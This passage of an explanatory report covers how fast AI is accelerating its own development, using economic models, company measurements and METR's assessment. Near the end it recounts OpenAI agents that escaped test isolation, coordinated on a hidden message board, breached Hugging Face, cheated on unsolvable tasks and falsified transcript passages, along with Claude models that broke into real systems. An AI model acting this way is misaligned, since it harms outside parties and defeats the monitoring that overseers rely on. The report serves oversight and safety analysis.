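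Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software and t is time, so the left side is the rate at which efficiency grows. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling them multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.5, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research input rises.

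When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Research input is then I = cA, where c is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on A alone. As software improves, the growth rate rises if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is less than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes a month.

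| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in time per doubling | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 months | 2.5 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 months | 16.7 months |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take about 15 months. The equation must fail before then, if only because software runs into physical limits. In the second case, progress slows down, but software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in under a year and a half. An r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway loop, but safety work could still struggle to keep up for a time.

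### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from data on the years when people did the research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

Erdil and colleagues had their best software data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently since 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into savings in computing power and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate a little more than one standard error below 1. Other fields have much less data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a measure of research input in three areas of AI. Eth and Davidson collected earlier estimates by Epoch AI.

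| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | – |

*GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, uses 1.25 as a typical figure for software. Erdil and colleagues estimate only about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, so software research seems to have had unusually high returns.

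The figure for language models is the most relevant, and even the low end of its range is above 1, but it rests on a poor measure of research input. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models depend on ideas from other fields. Most of them use the transformer, a design that includes a type of connection inspired by work on computer vision, and a count of language papers would leave that work out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

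Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's staff and computing power as the research input. Putting their growth rates into the formula gives an r of about 0.96, almost at the threshold. The true figure could be higher because this method leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated how quickly software progress would accelerate under the paper-based estimates. They averaged the estimates across the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. If r stayed at the level these values imply and nothing else held research back, software progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

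This timing depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers normally get in each other's way. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. It is hard to estimate λ from historical data because research input and efficiency have tended to rise together. Erdil and colleagues found that 67 years of figures for the US economy contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The data give a much better estimate of their ratio, which determines whether progress accelerates, than of their difference, which determines how fast.

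A larger worry is that economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research input many times within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce would produce any amount of progress immediately. In reality, some discoveries have to come before others, and experiments take time to run.

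### Forethought's forecast

Chan and colleagues' calculation starts at today's pace, but full automation would probably bring a sudden increase in research labour. Davidson and Thomas Houlden included this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's computing power stays fixed. They then ran a large number of simulations, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

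| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible further improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace from doubling the workforce | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In each simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, so every explosion eventually ends. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. The same gains happened within four months in about 40% and 10% of the simulations, respectively. "Years of progress" here means progress at the recent overall rate, from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress takes six years' worth of software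 improvement.

Many of these results require only a weak feedback loop. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that rate, a company would make eight years' worth of software improvement in a year, or four years' worth of overall progress. With the median inputs, each early doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. The initial speed-up therefore matters at least as much as r for the three-year result, while the ten-year result usually also requires substantial acceleration and distant limits.

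The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would become, and their answers imply that software progress would be about ten times as fast. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied that it would be 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight times to be cautious.

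They reached their median r by adjusting the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 in several steps. They doubled it because better training methods make models more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because researchers' computing power for experiments would no longer grow each year, and to 1.7 because some past discoveries worked only on newly available, larger hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the easy ideas people will have used up by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but the result depends on all of them. Without the two increases, r would be about 0.6 even before the last deduction.

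The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ computing operations. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴, which suggests that AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They then guess how far the brain is from the best possible learner, noting, for example, that people spend little of their lives in focused study. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

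The forecast also assumes that nobody stops to understand what the AI systems are doing, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. A company that completed these correction cycles would therefore go more slowly than forecast.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before might have far more good ideas than it could test. This is the main objection to an explosion driven by software alone, and its strength depends on how well research labour can replace computing power.

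The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing and labour can replace each other. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies raise the ratio of computing to labour they use by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

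To estimate σ, they compared wages, the price of computing, and the amounts of labour and computing that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. When they counted computing power directly, σ was 2.58, which means that labour could replace it well. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour could hardly replace experiments.

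Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used to train released models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't change σ, but the results could be badly wrong if the true ratio had shifted over the years. In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues called the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues described the evidence on computing power as mixed.

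The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers need to learn. As Eth and Davidson point out, better software reduces the compute needed to run a given experiment. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size, the same chips will run more and more of them. Experiments and research labour then both grow in step with A, and r above 1 is again enough for an explosion. But if companies use the better software to build more capable models, and experiments have to keep pace with those models, each experiment takes as much compute as before and the number of useful experiments stays fixed.

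Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers could often learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This may not be enough, because in Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate from a thousandth of the size gives a company only a one-time, thousandfold increase in the number of experiments it can run. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. It is also easier to predict how a familiar design will perform at a larger size than to discover which new designs will work at that size. The transformer gives large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with little, so a researcher limited to small experiments could have underrated it.

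AI researchers could also use their computing power better, for example by finding bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the answer is clear. They could concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools. These savings would probably be substantial, but most of them have a limit. Eliminating bugs, for example, can save only the computing power that bugs waste.

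Many economic models put σ at exactly 1, where limited computing power slows progress but never stops it. An explosion then requires r multiplied by labour's share of the research input to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the input, which cuts every estimate of r by two-thirds and puts all their central estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If they had cut it by two-thirds, their median would have been well below 1. Much of the disagreement about whether an explosion is likely therefore comes from this one adjustment, for which there is hardly any direct evidence.

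Software progress might speed up a great deal even if computing power eventually limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula with such a limit, where σ is about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take 12 days. Limited computing power may therefore prevent a runaway loop and still leave too little time for people who need months to find and fix a fault.

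Experiments could settle more of this question than further modelling. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. But testing whether ideas from small experiments work at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford.

### Training time, data and partial automation

The longest training runs for new models last three months or more. If every generation of AI took that long to train, software couldn't double every few days. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and the results barely changed. However, the test assumes that companies can keep shortening the runs as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much companies could shorten them.

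Data may limit some abilities more than others. AI systems can generate their own practice problems in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration could begin with narrow abilities, including those useful for AI research, while broader abilities improve more slowly.

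An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further progress depends on the process AI hasn't improved.

The equation with I = cA leaves out the years before full automation, when people still do part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this period and separates two effects of better technology, which lets the same chips do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters because research tasks depend on one another, so a huge surplus of AI labour on some tasks can't make up for a shortage of people on the rest.

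Cunningham and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require full automation. They estimate that software efficiency and research input, including computing for experiments, have each been tripling every year, so the returns to research are about 1. Tripling efficiency adds roughly seven points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, a seven-point gain would also have to triple research input, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

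Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain since early 2025 at about 9% per point. That figure relies on Anthropic employees' own estimate that AI made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

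## How much is AI speeding up its own development in 2026?

In June 2026, Anthropic published several measurements through its in-house Anthropic Institute, including its employees' estimate that AI made them four times as productive. The others cover how much code its engineers produce, how well its model Claude does the tasks people give it, and whether Claude can choose what to try next. Each measures part of the work of building AI, but none directly measures how fast the company's models are improving.

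### Measurements inside Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so it doesn't save the time those jobs would have taken. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 useful fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

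Anthropic tried to exclude such extra work from its staff survey. In March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

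Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test is a fair comparison between models, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns that the gain doesn't represent a speed-up in real training.

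Claude also does well on engineers' real requests. On the most open-ended requests, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of requests may have changed. Success also means only that Claude did what the engineer asked, which may not have been worth doing.

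To test whether Claude could choose a worthwhile next step, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of comparisons, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

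The researchers were unusually easy to beat in these cases because they had chosen badly in all of them. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers took a wrong turn at one decision in five, a model that won 64% of those comparisons and 20% of the rest would win about 29% overall. The 64% is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have better judgement than researchers.

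Claude agents have also run a research project from start to finish, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

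Anthropic also cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. Claude Opus 3 reached four minutes in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. METR could only put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, because it didn't have long enough tasks to measure further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

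Task length measures what AI can do, which can improve faster for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, including task length, but linked it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as others. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily improve models through training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

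### How unautomated steps limit the total speed

The steps that AI hasn't sped up limit the pace of AI research, just as they limit the pace of a correction cycle. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times as fast.

Imagine a research project that takes ten weeks, four of them spent writing code. The table gives the number of weeks for each stage.

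| Stage | Without AI | Coding 8 times as fast | Instant coding | Instant coding, twice as much review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Running experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding what to try | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewing the work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Overall speed | 1 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

Making coding eight times as fast makes the project only about one and a half times as fast, and even instant coding doesn't double its speed. To double it, AI would have to make about 57% of the work eight times as fast. The last column shows what happens if more code also means more checking. This has happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude check proposed changes too, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

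### Three futures and four models

Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ mainly in how long people's share of the work keeps limiting progress. In the first, the trend stalls. Models' research judgement may not improve with more data and computing power, or the world may run short of chips and electricity. Existing models would still change the economy as more people used them, but governments would have more time to adapt than in the other two. Anthropic considers this future unlikely because none of the trends it measures has levelled off yet.

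In the second future, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more, but its pace would depend on the steps that AI hadn't sped up. In June, Anthropic considered this the most likely outcome. It argued that AI could keep speeding up research even without good judgement of its own, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

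The third future is full recursive self-improvement, at a pace that depends on computing power and how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. People mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic is least sure what would happen to alignment in this future. The models might solve problems that people couldn't, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow worse with each generation.

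Specialists had disagreed along similar lines at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, set out four models of what might happen:

- In an explosion, AI automates more and more of the research, and each improvement helps it to overcome the next bottleneck. A 20% gain in productivity grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold.
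- In a fizzle, AI also automates more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going.
- Under Amdahl's law, some steps stay beyond AI, such as devising new research programmes or running data centres, and people remain closely involved.
- In an expanding pie, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. People who expect rapid progress can blame an AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard on the software that connects it to the computer, and people who expect slow progress can say that any newly automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Most of Anthropic's strongest results come from tasks where the AI didn't set the goal, so they fit either view. Toner and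 colleagues knew of no benchmarks for setting strategy or proposing research ideas, though Anthropic's next-step test is a rough attempt to measure the latter.

### Reports of faster progress since the summer

By September, Anthropic's chief executive was describing a much sharper change. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

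OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released that month, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

These figures show how much OpenAI's researchers use AI, but an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything valuable. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successes. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a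 few days. The company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), was more confident about where this would lead. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki strongly expects, based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Pachocki also attributes most progress to increasing computing power and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If this is right, a company is less likely to get very far by adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips.

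### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

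Their main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

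Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. He writes that including recent internal models makes this view hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mythos Preview looked like an isolated surprise in the spring, but now looks more like part of a faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a newer public model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra.

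METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that it soon might.

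In August, Anthropic had given the public a lower estimate, saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

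### From faster research to faster progress

Amdahl's law helps explain why an engineer can produce eight times as much code while the company's models improve only twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the acceleration in capabilities to the speed-up in research labour it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

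Suppose that better software and more training computation each contribute one unit of progress a year. If computation keeps growing at the same pace, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from software. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

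Cotra puts the acceleration in software progress at about two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the current requirement to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimate their speed-up at 12 times. The two figures are close, but neither is strong evidence, since Cotra's depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally and the staff's depends on their opinions of their own productivity.

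Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The findings count against the strictest theories of computing bottlenecks, because progress accelerated without faster growth in computing power. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs.

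Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes an early stall less likely, but it doesn't rule out the CSET workshop's models of slower progress. Toner and colleagues had warned that it is hard to tell whether a bottleneck doesn't exist or just hasn't begun to matter.

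### Whether growth has stayed smooth in inputs

At Anthropic, AI capabilities have accelerated relative to both time and training compute. But they may still be rising in step with computing power and research effort combined, because AI has probably increased research effort severalfold.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check this properly. Staff estimates of research effort are unreliable. Cotra inferred the increase in labour from the increase in capabilities, so that figure can't be used to test whether the two rose together. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that could have helped, but Anthropic redacted them, according to Bot Mutiny. The published evidence shows a steeper trend across several models, with no clear sign of a discontinuity.

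Even a smooth doubling of the pace makes correction harder. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every two months instead of every four, a developer would have to cut a three-month correction cycle to six weeks to keep the growth in each cycle the same.

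## What can be learned when the strongest models are used only inside companies?

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before relied partly on models that only the company could use. Keeping models internal complicates iterative deployment, which assumes that developers learn about their strongest systems by releasing them. As soon as a model can do AI research, its developer can use it to help build the next model, long before any customer tries it. The model's most consequential work may happen during that period, when few people are observing it.

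Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could already have interfered with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how the company uses and monitors the model, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment, and evaluators can't learn this by testing the model alone.

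### The public lag behind Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company did not release the model to the public, but let some companies use it to look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic's researchers were already using the model in March, so it was speeding up work on later models before the announcement.

Anyone who judged AI progress by Claude Opus 4.7, the weaker model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, would have thought nothing unusual had happened. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so public models that followed the trend would not have matched it until about November.

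The limited release gave society some time to adapt, since companies could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. But schools and most employers had nothing to adapt to. Engineers who use a model to look for bugs are also unlikely to learn how it responds to someone who asks for medical advice.

### Public and internal use compared

| | Public deployment | Internal deployment |
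|---|---|---|
| Users | Up to hundreds of millions of people with very different purposes | Mostly the developer's researchers and engineers, and the agents they run |
| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can try the model and publish what they find | Outsiders see what the company agrees to show them |
| Speed of correction | Users report obvious faults quickly, but customers may depend on the model | The company can stop the model at once, if someone notices the fault |
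| Harm if things go wrong | A fault can reach many people within days | Fewer people are exposed, but the model may have weaker safeguards and access to the company's systems |
| Time for society to adapt | People can get used to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive | Almost none until the company releases or describes the model |

Internal use involves few people but a lot of activity. At OpenAI, for example, research agents already work more hours than the researchers do. This volume should help expose rare failures that a small trial would miss.

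Someone still has to recognise the failure. ChatGPT users read most of what it writes to them and can complain about it, which is how OpenAI learned within days that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. When a company runs thousands of agents in an automated test, nobody reads most of their output. The company can record far more about these agents than a user could see, including their written reasoning, but it depends on its monitors to find signs of failure in those records.

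### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had learned useful lessons from using its long-running model internally. In July 2026, however, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

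METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board the agents had set up. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks with no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had done it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on their attempts to look up solutions. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

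Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Testing a single agent could not have revealed how agents influence each other in this way.

A public release might not have revealed this behavior either. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company had left these protections out of the original test to measure what its models could do. Users of a public version might therefore have seen good behavior from the same model that attacked other companies during internal tests.

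### Ten weeks of warning signs

According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for other agents during training on 12 May. An internal team noticed such messages, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

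The agents had a new one by 8 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, after another security alert, and connected the intrusion to its own agents the next day.

OpenAI therefore took 68 days from the first message to begin an effective response, and about seven weeks from the time its own staff first noticed something wrong. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by almost half in 68 days. If it doubled every two months, it would more than double by the time the company had only just begun to correct the problem.

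OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this sort of behaviour, so they might do less well on a failure that nobody has seen before.

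Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced training. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. New rules specify when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. These changes address the causes OpenAI identified, but in September another agent escaped its restrictions and the company paused training again.

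METR could check only part of this account. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement also excluded how well the safeguards and OpenAI's response worked. The history of missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent evidence of its own failings.

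The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents under investigation had falsified. Greenblatt reports that the falsified passages were easy to notice and that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But developers who learn from internal use depend on such records, and a more capable model might falsify them in ways that are harder to notice.

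Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Both companies' tests exposed outsiders to the models' failures, although those outsiders had no part in the tests and did not know about them.

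After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). These investigations begin after something has gone wrong. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can see its internal models and records, might notice trouble earlier.

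### METR at Anthropic

METR had already tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from agents working inside the companies.

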